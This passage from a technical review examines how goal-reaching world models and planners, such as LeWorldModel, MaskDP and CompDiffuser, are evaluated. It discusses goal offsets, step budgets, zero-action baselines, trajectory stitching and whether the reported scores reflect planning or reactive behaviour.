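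FF-JEPA may reach goals 75 steps away without planning over all 75 steps. One version of its second network predicts only the next subgoal, while another predicts three subgoals, covering 75 steps, and uses the first. Their success rates were close on the 75-step goals (88.7 and 91.8 percent) and from random starts (81.3 and 82.4 percent). The networks also differ in design and size, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it gives little sign that predicting beyond the next subgoal helped. PushT is also easier than the multi-goal test would be, because the block's final position is always the same. A network can't rely on memorizing a single destination when the tester chooses the goal state.

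When the model made its own subgoals, it failed in two ways. Some of the predicted states were of poor quality or left out the disc that does the pushing. In other cases the subgoal looked right but the disc drifted away from it, perhaps because it had started too far from where the subgoal placed it. The first kind of failure can't occur in the multi-goal test, because every goal is a state that the body has been in.

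Liu, Fang and colleagues retrieve subgoals from the training recordings. Their method searches for a stretch that starts with an image like the current one and ends with an image like the goal, then uses the image five steps into that stretch as the target. They tested it on four tasks with goals 100 to 150 steps away. A planner that plans five steps ahead succeeded in 9.2 percent of episodes when its target was the final goal and in 59.8 percent when its targets were the retrieved images. On every task, two rounds of search towards a nearby target worked better than thirty rounds towards the final goal.

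Much of the foresight in this method comes from the recordings. Liu, Fang and colleagues also tried executing the recorded actions from the best-matching stretch, looking up a new match every five steps and making no predictions. This succeeded 83.0 percent of the time. Using the world model to choose among eight recorded action sequences, with a retrieved image as the target, raised success only to 83.8 percent. The world model helped more when they first knocked the body off course with five preset actions, raising success from 65.6 to 72.3 percent. They had removed the test episodes from the recordings, so the method wasn't replaying those episodes, but the actions from a good match were often enough to succeed.

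### Waypoints in a trajectory model

Nearby goals can also help models that do not search. In *Waypoint Transformer*, Badrinath, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2023) found this benefit in an autoregressive trajectory model that learns by copying recorded actions. They trained a separate network to take the current state and the final goal and predict the state $K$ steps later. The trajectory model receives this predicted state, the waypoint, in place of the final goal.

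On a large AntMaze task, the model scored 72.5 with waypoints and 33.0 with only the final goal, using the same architecture and training settings. The recordings for this task rarely connect the start to the goal, so part of the gain comes from joining pieces of different routes. Waypoints about 30 steps ahead worked best, and scores fell steadily for shorter or longer distances. The model scored 44.5 with waypoints placed by hand, so a nearby target isn't enough if it is poorly chosen.

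Badrinath and colleagues explain the benefit with a row of states in which the only choices are to stay or to move one state forward. The recordings come from a policy that stays with probability $\lambda$. Every recording eventually reaches the end of the row, so a distant goal there says nothing about which action to copy, and the model moves forward with probability $1-\lambda$, just like the recorded policy. Now give it the next state as a waypoint, due in $K$ steps. In the recordings that match, exactly one of the $K$ actions was a move forward, and it is equally likely to have been any of them. The model therefore moves forward now with probability

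$$P(\text{forward}\mid\text{waypoint})=\frac1K .$$

With $\lambda=0.8$ and $K=2$, this is 50 percent instead of 20.

The example works because the waypoint requires faster progress than the recorded policy usually made, which averaged only 0.4 states in two steps. The real waypoint network is trained to minimise squared error, which pulls its predictions towards the average recorded outcome, so its waypoints may not require such fast progress. In the maze, they probably helped more by showing which way to turn. Without them, the ant sometimes turned the wrong way, and it got past the middle of the maze in 45 percent of runs, compared with 87 percent with waypoints.

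In the multi-goal test, the tester supplies the intermediate goals that a waypoint network would otherwise generate. CurrMask's goals are closer together than the spacing that worked best in the maze.

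## How do the choice of goals and the step budget change the result?

Researchers usually test latent world models with a single goal and report a success rate, which is simpler than the multi-goal test. They choose how far away the goal is and how many steps the model may take. In one environment, different choices gave the same network success rates of 84 percent and 14 percent.

### One start, one goal, one budget

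Many researchers have copied the evaluation settings from *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026). They start the simulator in a random state from a recorded trajectory and use the camera image from 25 steps later in that trajectory as the goal. The model has 50 steps to reach it. In TwoRoom, an arena about 192 units wide, the agent succeeds if it comes within 16 units of the goal.

LeWorldModel reaches a goal by search. The program encodes the current image and the goal image, then draws 300 random action sequences, each 25 steps long. For each sequence the network predicts the final encoded state $\hat z_H$, and the program computes its cost from the encoded goal $z_g$:

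$$C=\lVert \hat z_H-z_g\rVert_2^2 .$$

The planner keeps the 30 best-scoring sequences, draws new ones around them and repeats this up to 30 times on PushT and 10 times on the other tasks. The agent then carries out all 25 steps of the plan before the planner receives a new image.

Each plan covers 25 steps, so a 50-step budget allows exactly two. The first plan covers the same number of steps that the recorded body took to reach the goal, and the second can correct any remaining error. The standard offset suits this planner unusually well because it equals the planning horizon.

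Like the multi-goal test, the LeWorldModel test takes the start and the goal from one recording and gives full credit for reaching the goal at a single moment. But it has no intermediate goals, gives no partial credit and uses an image as the goal instead of a full state. Timing also matters less because LeWorldModel has twice as many steps as the recorded body took, whereas MaskDP had five more than the recorded body took.

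### Why take the goal from the same recording?

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) argue for this choice in *stable-worldmodel*. Their software platform runs the test on many models and environments. For a recording with observations $o_0,\dots,o_T$, the test starts at $o_t$ and uses $o_{t+\Delta}$ as the goal, where $\Delta$ is the goal offset. As in the multi-goal test, this guarantees that the goal is reachable, so the tester can attribute a failure to the model or the planner. The tester can also change the offset and the source of the recordings separately, for example by keeping 25-step goals but switching from expert to random behaviour.

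The platform can also let the simulator draw a fresh start and goal for each episode, which gives up this guarantee.

A recording proves that the body can reach the goal in $\Delta$ steps, but not in fewer, so the guarantee holds only if the step budget is at least $\Delta$. Du and colleagues allowed 50 steps for goals 100 steps away, so their recordings did not prove that the task was possible. Many such goals are probably still reachable within the budget, since recorded bodies rarely take the shortest route, but the tester has to check this another way.

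Nor does the guarantee make a goal a useful test. A goal that the body has already reached at the start is also reachable.

### The same weights at 84 and 14 percent

Maes and colleagues reported that LeWorldModel reached about 87 percent of its goals on TwoRoom, while comparable models reached 97 to 100 percent. This was odd because TwoRoom is their simplest environment. Singh (2026), an independent researcher, later tried to reproduce the result in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, rebuilding the model from its paper and code, training four versions for about 24 dollars in total and running every test on a laptop.

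Before reporting any results for these versions, Singh tested the weights that Maes and colleagues had released. Their paper's appendix put TwoRoom goals 100 steps ahead with a budget of 150 steps, but the released configuration file put them 25 steps ahead with a budget of 50. The model reached 42 of 50 goals with the configuration file's values, consistent with the reported 87 percent, and seven with the appendix's values. The paper's current text gives 25 and 50.

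Singh also tried another kind of goal. The policy that produced the recordings was heading for a target in each episode, and Singh used that target as the goal whether or not the policy reached it.

| Goal | Step budget | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| The state 25 steps later | 50 | 84.0% |
| The state 100 steps later | 50 | 12.0% |
| The state 100 steps later | 150 | 14.0% |
| The recorded policy's target, in episodes where it got there | 150 | 14.0% |
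| The recorded policy's target, in all episodes | 150 | 8.0% |

The first and last rows use the same fifty episodes, the same weights and the same planner. In 39 episodes the model reached the goal only under the first definition, and in one episode only under the last. Distance probably explains the drop, since the goals were on average 46 units away in the first row and about 136 in the last. A lack of time doesn't explain it, because the model had three times as many steps in the last row. With the distant goals, the agent finished 133 units away on average, and in 29 of the 50 episodes it finished further from its goal than it had started.

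Singh instead attributes the poor results with 100-step goals to the dataset, not the planner. TwoRoom recordings have at most 101 frames, so only the 6,056 (out of 10,000) that ran to this limit contain two states 100 steps apart. The limit was a timeout, and the recorded policy had reached its target in only 91 of those 6,056. The goal is therefore usually wherever an unsuccessful policy was when its time ran out.

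This seems too strong. In the fourth row of the table, the recorded policy reached every goal, but the model reached only 14 percent of them. One of Singh's versions reached 80 percent of the 100-step goals on the same fifty episodes, so those goals can't be the whole problem.

The timeouts do show, though, that raising the offset changes which recordings enter the test and where the episodes start, as well as how far away the goals are. At an offset of 100, each eligible recording has only one possible starting point, its first frame, while at 25 there are 66 on average.

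Scores can differ even when the goal offset and step budget are the same. With goals 100 steps away and a 50-step budget, Du and colleagues measured 36 percent for LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, while Singh measured 12 percent. Du and colleagues reported the best of several planning schedules, which may explain part of the gap.

### The best predictor was not the best planner

World models learn to predict, and choosing one for planning would be easier if the model with the smallest prediction error also planned best. Singh compared the released weights with two of the rebuilt versions. The early version received only one action in every five, so its network had to infer the rest, while the corrected version received them all. In the table, an error of 1 means that the model predicts no better than assuming nothing moves.

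| Model | One-step prediction error | Offset 25, budget 50 | Offset 100, budget 50 | Offset 100, budget 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Released weights | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

With 25-step goals, success rises as prediction improves, but the evidence for this is weak. The corrected version reached every goal that the released weights reached and five more, which gives a $p$-value of 0.0625. Three equally good models would also fall into this order by chance one time in six.

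The reversal at a distance of 100 steps is much harder to attribute to chance. The early version had the worst predictions but was by far the best planner at this distance. With the 50-step budget, it reached 23 goals that the released weights missed, and missed only two that the released weights reached.

The larger step budget raised the early version's success rate by 26 percentage points, so that version had often been heading toward its goal when it ran out of steps. The other two models gained 2 and 6 points. After 50 steps, the early version was on average 40 units from its goal, while the other two were 122 and 117 units away, further than an agent that moved at random (111).

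Singh suggests that a more accurate model sharpens the differences between candidate plans, so the search settles on actions close to the maximum. The cost function depends only on where a plan ends, and the agent travels too far. Singh didn't test this explanation. Another possible explanation is that the early version receives one image at a time, while the other two receive three. The original paper gives a history of one image for TwoRoom, but the shape of the released weights shows that the released model takes three. Separating the two explanations would require training models that differ in only one of these respects.

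Results on PushT also suggest that prediction error is a poor guide to whether a plan will succeed. Maes and colleagues used their platform to record LeWorldModel's prediction error on 256 trajectories in each of four conditions, ranging from expert training data to random behaviour with altered colours and shapes. Errors were larger in the less familiar conditions, but the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped. This test compared episodes for one model, whereas Singh compared different models, so it doesn't replicate the reversal.

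Singh's results come from one environment, with one training seed per model and fifty episodes per setting. With so few episodes, the 95 percent interval around the 84 percent figure is wide, from 71.5 to 91.7 percent.

### Goals that need a detour

Another experiment by Singh gives a reason not to generalise from one trained model. If the planner treats straight-line closeness as progress, it should do worse on TwoRoom goals in the other room, which the agent can reach only through the door.

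Singh matched 110 goals in the same room with 110 in the other room at nearly identical straight-line distances, and published the list of episodes before running them. A simple controller with access to the true positions reached all 220 goals within the step budget, so none of them was impossible.

| Model | Same room | Other room | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 79.1% | 40.0% | +39.1 points |
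| Early version, with the planner's action scale corrected | 74.5% | 61.8% | +12.7 points |
| Corrected version | 14.5% | 20.9% | −6.4 points |

The first result would have been convincing on its own ($p=3.4\times10^{-8}$). It shrank by two thirds when Singh corrected how the planner supplied actions to the same network, and disappeared with another network. The corrected version reached so few goals of either kind that a real difference could be hard to detect, so the last row doesn't prove that walls make no difference.

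The offset also affects how often a detour is necessary. Of the 6,056 possible 100-step goals, 4,373 (72 percent) are in the other room. The recorded policy starts by walking straight towards the door, so most goals 25 steps after the first frame can probably be reached in a straight line. If so, moving the goal from step 25 to step 100 changes the task from walking straight to finding a way round a wall.

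### How much does doing nothing score?

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often an agent would succeed by accident. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) measured this for ten environments while testing a model that learns to predict states and choose actions together. They used two controls that ignore the goal. One always outputs zero as its action, and the other acts at random.

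| Task, with 25-step goals | Zero action | Random actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cube, original success check | 42.7% | 44.0% |
| Cube, stricter success check | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| ToolHang | 22.7% | 26.0% |
| Two-Room | 7.3% | 25.3% |
| Reacher | 3.3% | 12.0% |
| Push-T | 0.0% | 1.3% |

On Cube, the robot-arm task, taking no action counted as a success in 42.7 percent of episodes. The original check required only that the cube be within 4 centimetres of its position in the goal image. For part of each recording, the arm is presumably moving toward the cube or away from it, so the cube is often in the same place 25 steps later and an idle arm passes the check. When Fu and colleagues also required the gripper to be within 4 centimetres of its position in the goal image, the success rate for taking no action fell to 2.7 percent.

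They didn't report a similar correction for ToolHang, where a robot has to place a tool precisely. LeWorldModel reached 35.4 percent of the goals there and LeWAM 94.7 percent. Suppose that a model succeeds in every episode where doing nothing is enough. If $S$ is its success rate and $F$ is the zero-action rate, its success rate on the remaining episodes is

$$\frac{S-F}{1-F}.$$

Without the free successes, LeWorldModel's score falls from about a third to about 16 percent, while LeWAM's hardly changes, at about 93 percent.

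The two controls, standing still and moving at random, detect different problems. On Two-Room, an agent that stands still succeeds only if it starts close enough to the goal. An agent that moves at random can also wander into the target circle, and it scored 25.3 percent. Longer offsets make these chance successes rarer. In Singh's tests, random actions reached 18 percent of the 25-step goals and at most 2 percent of the 100-step ones.

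These controls raise a doubt about an earlier result from Du and colleagues, who found that LeWorldModel's success on Cube fell to 44 percent at 50 steps and then stayed about the same up to 100. An idle arm scored close to 44 percent at 25 steps under the original check. If Du and colleagues used that check, some of the successes on the plateau could be trials in which the cube never had to move. A zero-action score at the longer offsets would show whether this is so.

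### Removing the easy pairs

The simplest remedy is to discard any start-goal pair whose start already meets the success criterion, as the protocol in *Joint World Action Models through Differentiable Trajectory Optimization* does. The effect depends on the task. On TwoRoom, Singh's corrected version scored 94.0 percent on all fifty episodes and 93.8 percent without the two trivial ones. On Cube with the original check, the same filter could remove around two fifths of the episodes.

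Such a filter still keeps pairs that require some movement but no foresight, such as those with a goal straight ahead in an empty room. To test planning, a tester could keep only the pairs that require a detour. In TwoRoom, these are pairs with the goal in the other room. In PushT, they could be pairs where the disc has to move away from the block before it can push from the correct side.

The recorded route doesn't reliably show which pairs qualify, because a poor policy may wander when a straight path would work. The tester has to work out whether any good route avoids the detour. A score on the filtered pairs averages over harder cases, so testers shouldn't present it as comparable to an unfiltered score.

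### Raising the offset and the budget together

If the offset grows while the budget stays at 50 steps, the goal gets further away and the body also has fewer spare steps to reach it. Difficulty tiers avoid this by raising the budget along with the offset. For example, an easy tier could have goals 25 steps away and a budget of 50, a middle tier 50 and 100, and a hard tier 100 and 200. The body then always has twice as many steps as the recorded body took, so a falling score is easier to attribute to distance.

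Published tests differ widely in the ratio of step budget to goal offset. The budget is twice the offset in the standard LeWorldModel test, 1.5 times the offset in the 100-step TwoRoom test, and half the offset in Du and colleagues' hardest setting.

A drawback of tiers is that they can't show how much of a change in a model's performance between tiers comes from the budget. Singh's results separate the effect of the budget from that of the goals because they include 100-step goals with both budgets. The 50-step column was needed to show that the early version was short of time and the other two were not. A tiered test could add one such setting with little extra work.

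A tier's difficulty also depends on the recordings its goals come from. An expert covers more ground in 25 steps than a policy that takes a less direct route, so 25-step goals from the two sources differ in difficulty. Tiers are even less comparable across tasks, because 25 steps make up 27 percent of an average TwoRoom recording but only 13 percent of an average PushT recording.

### What a score has to state

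The goal offset and the step budget are the minimum to report, but they aren't enough to make scores comparable. With 25-step goals on PushT, LeWorldModel scored 96.0 percent in Maes and colleagues' own test, but 68.7 percent when Fu and colleagues trained and tested it. Fu and colleagues used recordings of noisy behaviour instead of expert demonstrations, and they started every episode in this comparison at the first frame of a recording.

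The starting frame can greatly affect the result. In the same comparison, LeWorldModel and LeWAM both reached every 25-step goal on Cube. The arm probably only approaches the cube in the first 25 steps, which would make the task easy for both. With goals 50 steps from the first frame, LeWAM reached 88 percent and LeWorldModel reached none.

A paper can also keep copied settings after its source has corrected them. Fu and colleagues used 100-step goals and a 150-step budget on Two-Room, citing LeWorldModel, but the current version of that paper gives 25-step goals and a 50-step budget. Their average over ten tasks therefore combines one long test with nine short ones. They report their two Two-Room controls with the 25-step results, so those controls don't give the floor for the longer test.

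The way the tester connects the model to the planner also affects the score. In Singh's first attempt, the planner supplied actions at the wrong scale, and the released weights scored 46 percent instead of 84. Every automatic check passed, but Singh noticed the mistake because most of the failed attempts ended further from the goal than they had started. By contrast, cutting the number of search rounds from 30 to 10 left the score at 42 out of 50.

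To let others compare a new model with a published score, the publication therefore has to identify the recordings, explain how the tester chose the starting frames, and state whether the offset is exact or a maximum. It also has to state the step budget, the success check and its tolerance, and whether the body must end at the goal or only reach it once. It should include the planner's range, how often it replans, and any pairs the tester removed. The zero-action and random scores should come from the same episodes as the model's score. Publishing the list of episodes, as Singh did for the matched pairs, improves the comparison further because two models can then attempt exactly the same goals.

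## Can a model reach goals that no recorded trajectory links to the start?

In the MaskDP and CurrMask tests, every goal comes from the same recording as its start, and the same controllers produced the test recordings and the training data. The model was trained on thousands of recordings similar to the test ones. A trained Walker repeats much the same stride, so for almost any start and goal 20 steps apart in a test recording, some training recording probably contains near copies of both, also 20 steps apart. A model can then get close to the goal by reproducing what usually comes next.

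Liu and colleagues' test with noisier training recordings, from controllers that were still learning, partly checks this. MaskDP kept its lead over both baselines on near-expert goals, so it doesn't need training recordings as skilful as the behaviour in the test. But recordings of a controller's learning presumably run until it is fairly good, so they probably include many competent strides among the clumsy ones. Each goal still came from the same recording as its start, too.

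A harder test uses a start and a goal that never occur in the same training recording. A model that reaches such a goal by joining parts of different recordings is *stitching*.

### A small example

*Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) defines "stitching" as a kind of combinatorial generalisation in which the recordings contain the start and the goal separately, but never in the same trajectory. Researchers also use the term more loosely, for finding a rare shortcut in the recordings or for improving on the policy that produced them.

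Suppose half of the recordings go from A through B to D, and the other half go from E through B to C. The model is then tested on going from A to C. The recordings include both steps of this route, A to B and B to C, but no single recording contains both A and C.

To define the test pairs, Ghugare and colleagues imagine a policy that copies the average recorded behaviour in each state, whatever kind of recording it comes from. If $\beta_h$ is the policy behind recordings of kind $h$, the copy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

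$$\beta(a\mid s)=\sum_h \beta_h(a\mid s)\,p(h\mid s),$$

where $p(h\mid s)$ is the probability that a recording passing through $s$ is of kind $h$. At B, both kinds are equally common and only one continues to C, so the copy moves to C with probability $0\cdot\tfrac12+1\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac12$.

| Journey | Recordings that start at A | Runs of the copy that start at A |
|---|---|---|
| A to D | 100% | 50% |
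| A to C | 0% | 50% |

The difference is easy to miss because the copy visits each state as often as the recordings do, and only the pairs of states differ. Ghugare and colleagues measure stitching by comparing a model's success rate on pairs from the copy's runs with its success rate on pairs from the recordings. If the model stitches well, the two rates are similar.

### Why copying offers no guarantee

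A supervised goal-conditioned model learns from triples of a state, an action and a later state of the same trajectory, which serves as the goal. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,g)}\left[\log \pi(a\mid s,g)\right].$$

In the example, A occurs with B and D as goals but never with C. If other recordings leave A by another exit and reach a dead end, two networks that agree on every recorded pair but choose different exits from A when the goal is C have the same training loss. More recordings from the same policies wouldn't change this, because none would contain the missing pair. A network might still choose the right exit, perhaps because C resembles D, but that choice doesn't lower the training loss. The same argument applies to masked trajectory models, because the visible states in each training example all come from one trajectory.

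Ghugare and colleagues found that test pairs of start and goal described as unseen in D4RL, an older collection of recordings, did occur together there. They built new maze datasets to avoid this flaw. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (Luo, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) reports that on these datasets RvS, a supervised method, reached 17 percent of its goals in a small maze, 1 percent in a medium maze and 3 percent in a large maze.

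Their remedy is to change the goals in the training data. For a recorded step from A towards B, they find another recording that passes near B and replace the goal B with a later state from that recording, such as C. The training data then contain the correct first step for getting from A to C. With this change, RvS reached 76, 21 and 31 percent of its goals in the three mazes.

### Is temporal-difference learning necessary?

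Temporal-difference learning joins routes in another way. It trains a *value function*, $Q(s,a,g)$, which estimates how useful action $a$ is in state $s$ for reaching goal $g$. Each estimate draws on the estimate for the next state:

$$Q(s,a,g)\leftarrow r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a',g).$$

Let the reward $r$ be 1 for arriving at C and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma=0.9$. The step from B to C is worth 1, and the exit to the dead end is worth 0. The step from A to B is worth $0.9\times1=0.9$, even though no recording goes from A to C. To learn these values, the training program has to use C as a goal for steps from recordings that never reached C.

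Monte Carlo methods instead learn from the total reward that followed in the same run. No run from A earned the reward for C, so researchers have usually thought that these methods can't stitch.

Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, question this view. Two recordings can easily share a state on a small grid, but they almost never do when a state consists of many continuous numbers, as the Walker's does. The paper compares an ant crawling on a sheet of paper, which often crosses its own path, with a fly in an empty room, which rarely does. Where paths don't cross, temporal-difference learning also depends on the network giving similar values to similar states. If much of the stitching comes from this generalisation, Monte Carlo methods might benefit from it too.

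In two experiments, agents carried boxes to targets on a grid. In the first, agents moved boxes only to an adjacent quarter of the board during training, then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter in the test. In the second, some boxes were already on their targets during training, but none were in the test. Monte Carlo agents did stitch, meaning they combined parts of different training trajectories, and in the second experiment their performance often dropped about as little from training to test as that of temporal-difference agents. The temporal-difference agents were slightly better overall, but enlarging the network that estimates values made much more difference than the choice of method.

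The diagonal task became much harder as the number of boxes grew, even with temporal-difference learning. An agent could leave some boxes in the middle quarter while it carried others to the goal. This produced arrangements that had never occurred in training, where knowing both halves of the route doesn't help much.

These agents learned by acting on a grid, so the results apply only loosely to models trained on fixed recordings of a Walker. They do suggest that a model may be able to stitch trajectories together even if nothing guarantees it. A larger masked model might do this even though a five-layer one does not.

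### Short recordings in large mazes

OGBench, a public benchmark for reaching goals from fixed recordings, includes datasets made for stitching. In its maze versions, each recording covers at most four blocks of the maze, while the test routes are up to 30 blocks long. A 30-block route therefore needs pieces of at least eight recordings. Luo and colleagues ran 20 episodes of each maze's five start-goal tasks, with small random changes to the start and goal, and repeated this with five seeds. The main score is the success rate, where an episode succeeds if the body gets close to the goal's location, whatever its posture.

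Luo and colleagues' model, CompDiffuser, learns to generate short segments by diffusion. At test time it generates $K$ overlapping segments together, following

$$p(\tau\mid s_0,g)\propto p(\tau_1\mid s_0,\tau_2)\,\prod_{k=2}^{K-1}p(\tau_k\mid\tau_{k-1},\tau_{k+1})\;p(\tau_K\mid\tau_{K-1},g).$$

Only the first segment depends directly on the start, and only the last on the goal. Each segment also depends on the unfinished versions of its neighbours, so the influence of both ends spreads towards the middle over many rounds of noise removal. The program merges the segments into one path, and a small separate network picks actions to follow it.

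Merging segments can fail where two routes are open, because one segment may enter the upper corridor while its neighbour leaves by the lower one, so the merged path runs through a wall. Lee, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning*, found that only 15 to 60 percent of CompDiffuser's plans for an ant in the largest maze avoided the walls, depending on the task. Their method, RCD, adds noise to a draft plan, removes the noise and measures how much the plan has changed. A plausible plan changes very little, so a larger change suggests a flaw such as a path that falls between two corridors. RCD then adjusts the plan to reduce both this change and any mismatch between overlapping segments.

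MCDC, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Marginal-Preserving Coupled Diffusion Composition for Long-Horizon Planning*, only changes the noise from which the segments start, making it similar in neighbouring segments. In a simplified model with two equally good routes at each overlap, neighbours whose noise has correlation $\chi$ choose the same route with probability

$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\chi}{\pi}.$$

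In Zhang and colleagues' main settings, most neighbouring segments have a correlation of 0.55, which raises the probability that they match from 50 to about 69 percent. The expected number of mismatches in a nine-segment plan falls from 4 to about 2.4.

The table gives success rates in percent on the stitching datasets. Decision Diffuser generates the whole trajectory at once instead of composing segments, and goal cloning imitates recorded actions, taking the goal as an extra input. The RCD figures come from Lee and colleagues, and the rest come from Zhang and colleagues.

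| Body and maze | Goal cloning | Decision Diffuser | CompDiffuser | MCDC | RCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Medium | 23.2 | 76.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100 |
| Point, Large | 4.4 | 32.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 100 |
| Point, Giant | 0.0 | 0.0 | 68.0 | 77.6 | 100 |
| Ant, Medium | 52.6 | 59.8 | 94.0 | 98.0 | 97 |
| Ant, Large | 1.8 | 0.2 | 83.6 | 96.0 | 91 |
| Ant, Giant | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.2 | 76.6 | 89 |
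| Humanoid, Medium | 26.2 | 63.4 | 91.2 | 94.4 | 93 |
| Humanoid, Large | 4.2 | 13.4 | 73.8 | 79.8 | 79 |
| Humanoid, Giant | 0.0 | 20.4 | 42.0 | 54.6 | 62 |

Composing segments helps everywhere, and in the Large and Giant mazes it often turns near-total failure into frequent success. The exception is Decision Diffuser with the humanoid, which scores 20.4 percent in the Giant maze, higher than in the Large one. The humanoid may have twice as many steps in the Giant maze, which would give it more chances to reach the goal by accident.

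The comparison between MCDC and RCD is rougher, because they come from different papers. CompDiffuser's scores in the two papers agree to within 6 points, which is reassuring. But with the humanoid in the Giant maze, the two papers report 42 and 44 percent for CompDiffuser, while Luo and colleagues originally reported 67 percent. That gap is larger than MCDC's improvement, and neither MCDC nor RCD reaches 67 percent.

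Replanning accounts for part of these scores. With the ant in the Giant maze, Lee and colleagues measured 29 percent for CompDiffuser without replanning and 67 percent with it, compared with 69 and 89 percent for RCD.

Planning is also easier in the mazes than in the multi-goal test, because the maze plans contain only horizontal positions. When Luo and colleagues added the ant's joint positions to the plan, success in the Giant maze fell from 65 to 41 percent, and adding joint velocities as well lowered it to 28 percent. In the Medium maze, these additions made almost no difference. MaskDP and CurrMask have to fill in full states, so a version of their test that required stitching might be much harder than the maze scores suggest.

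*HorizonFlow* reports even higher success rates on OGBench mazes, averaging 94.2 percent across the same three bodies and three sizes, compared with 75.4 for the next best method. In the Giant mazes it reached 97.1 percent with the point, 86.5 with the ant and 95.5 with the humanoid. But these are probably not stitching results, because HorizonFlow and its competitors likely trained on OGBench's longer recordings, in which a single run can cover much of a maze. This would explain why HIQL, which learns values and uses them to choose subgoals, scores 65 percent with the ant in the Giant maze in that comparison but 21 percent in Luo and colleagues' stitching results.

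### Goals from unfamiliar behaviour

Stitching connects a start and a goal that both appear in the training data but never in the same trajectory. In Wen and colleagues' experiments with M³PC, the goals, such as the splits, were outside the training data. M³PC's success is good evidence that it can extend its movements to an unfamiliar posture, but the researchers had already linked the start to the goal by supplying the subgoals.

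*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) takes latent world models trained on four standard tasks and tests them on eight variants with different goals. In PushT's recordings, for example, the disc approaches the T-shaped block and pushes it, while in the variant Avoid-T the disc has to keep away from the block. Statistical checks confirm that the variants contain familiar positions and actions, but many of their combinations are rare in the training data.

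The table gives success rates in percent for PushT and its variants. The Sensorimotor World Model is similar to LeWorldModel, but it also learns to infer which action led from one observation to the next. The last column is for a predictor that receives the true positions and angles instead of images.

| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor World Model | Predictor with true state |
|---|---|---|---|
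| PushT | 84.7 | 84.7 | 92.7 |
| Avoid-T | 27.3 | 85.3 | 100.0 |
| Anti-goal, with contact | 56.7 | 50.7 | 81.3 |
| StackT, with contact | 46.0 | 32.0 | 70.7 |

LeWorldModel's collapse on Avoid-T is striking because moving a disc through open space is easier than pushing a block. Nam and colleagues suggest that a model can predict its training recordings well while largely ignoring the actions. If $\pi$ is the policy that made the recordings and $T$ gives the true effect of each action, the recorded states follow

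$$T^\pi(s'\mid s)=\int T(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,da.$$

In the recordings, the disc nearly always moves towards the block when it is far away, so a network can predict an approach without using the action. Its prediction is then wrong when a planner proposes moving away. Consistent with this, Nam and colleagues found that changing the action altered the predictions less in regions where the recorded behaviour was most one-sided. This is a correlation, though, and the Sensorimotor World Model's success shows that the recordings contain enough information for Avoid-T.

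Variants that involve contact are harder even with the true state. On another task, the same kind of predictor succeeded 74.0 percent of the time at inserting a peg, but only 16.7 percent of the time at pulling one out.

In AnyGoal, each start and goal still come from one recording, 25 steps apart, so it doesn't test stitching. But it does remove the advantage described at the start of this section, because the agent in the test recordings was pursuing a different aim from the one in the training data. MaskDP could be tested the same way, with goals from a controller trained for a task that is absent from MaskDP's training data.

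### When does the joining happen?

A model that stitches has no complete recorded journey to repeat. That rules out one alternative to planning, but the model may have joined the routes during training. In the small example, an agent with a trained value function stands at A and compares a value of 0.9 for the exit to B with 0 for the dead end. It then acts as a reactive policy, picking the higher value without working out that B or C comes next.

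Policies that output one action at a time, without generating a route, do well on some stitching tasks. QRL trains such a policy using a learned quasimetric distance to the goal. In Luo and colleagues' results, it reached 50 percent of the goals with the point agent in the Giant maze, while CompDiffuser reached 53 percent with a single plan and no replanning. QRL never succeeded with the ant in the Giant maze. RvS with altered training goals also learns to stitch without generating a route, by copying actions.

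The evidence that CompDiffuser and RCD plan comes from how they produce actions. They use the same trained segment model but assemble routes differently at test time. With the ant in the Giant maze and no replanning, the change in assembly method raised success from 29 to 69 percent, so the result depended on working out later states before acting. If a masked model passed a stitching test, it would be harder to tell whether it had planned. It might join the two routes while filling in the sequence, or its weights might already contain the right first action for that start and goal.

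## Do the scores show planning or reaction?

A closed-loop score alone can't show whether a model is planning or reacting, because a model running closed loop is hard to distinguish from a reactive policy by its behavior. A large enough table, with one action for each combination of current state, goal state and number of steps left, could get the same score as MaskDP. So a good closed-loop score shows at most that a model did better than a specific reactive policy.

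Liu and colleagues made three comparisons that bear on whether MaskDP plans or reacts. They tested it against a reactive baseline, ran it without new observations, and hid its later goals.

### Beating a weak reactive baseline

In the single-goal test, the goal is 15 to 19 steps ahead, and the model gets three extra steps to reach it. The table gives the average closest-state distance for models trained on all of a body's tasks together.

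| Task | Goal-MLP | Goal-GPT | MaskDP, open loop | MaskDP, closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruped run | 17.825 | 18.224 | 13.214 | 12.926 |
| Quadruped walk | 22.977 | 23.361 | 14.892 | 15.428 |
| Walker run | 8.600 | 8.977 | 10.242 | 6.233 |
| Walker walk | 5.550 | 6.083 | 6.584 | 4.042 |
| Walker stand | 4.096 | 4.137 | 3.422 | 2.248 |
| Cheetah run | 1.634 | 2.953 | 1.924 | 1.939 |
| Cheetah run backward | 1.694 | 2.980 | 1.378 | 1.395 |

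Closed-loop MaskDP comes 18 to 45 percent closer to the goal than Goal-MLP on six of the seven tasks. On Cheetah run, Goal-MLP comes closer by 0.305, more than twice the variation between MaskDP's seeds. Training on both Cheetah tasks at once, instead of Cheetah run alone, raised MaskDP's distance from 1.385 to 1.939 and Goal-MLP's from 1.377 to 1.634. A reactive policy is therefore enough to match or beat MaskDP on Cheetah run, though MaskDP could still be planning there, but badly.

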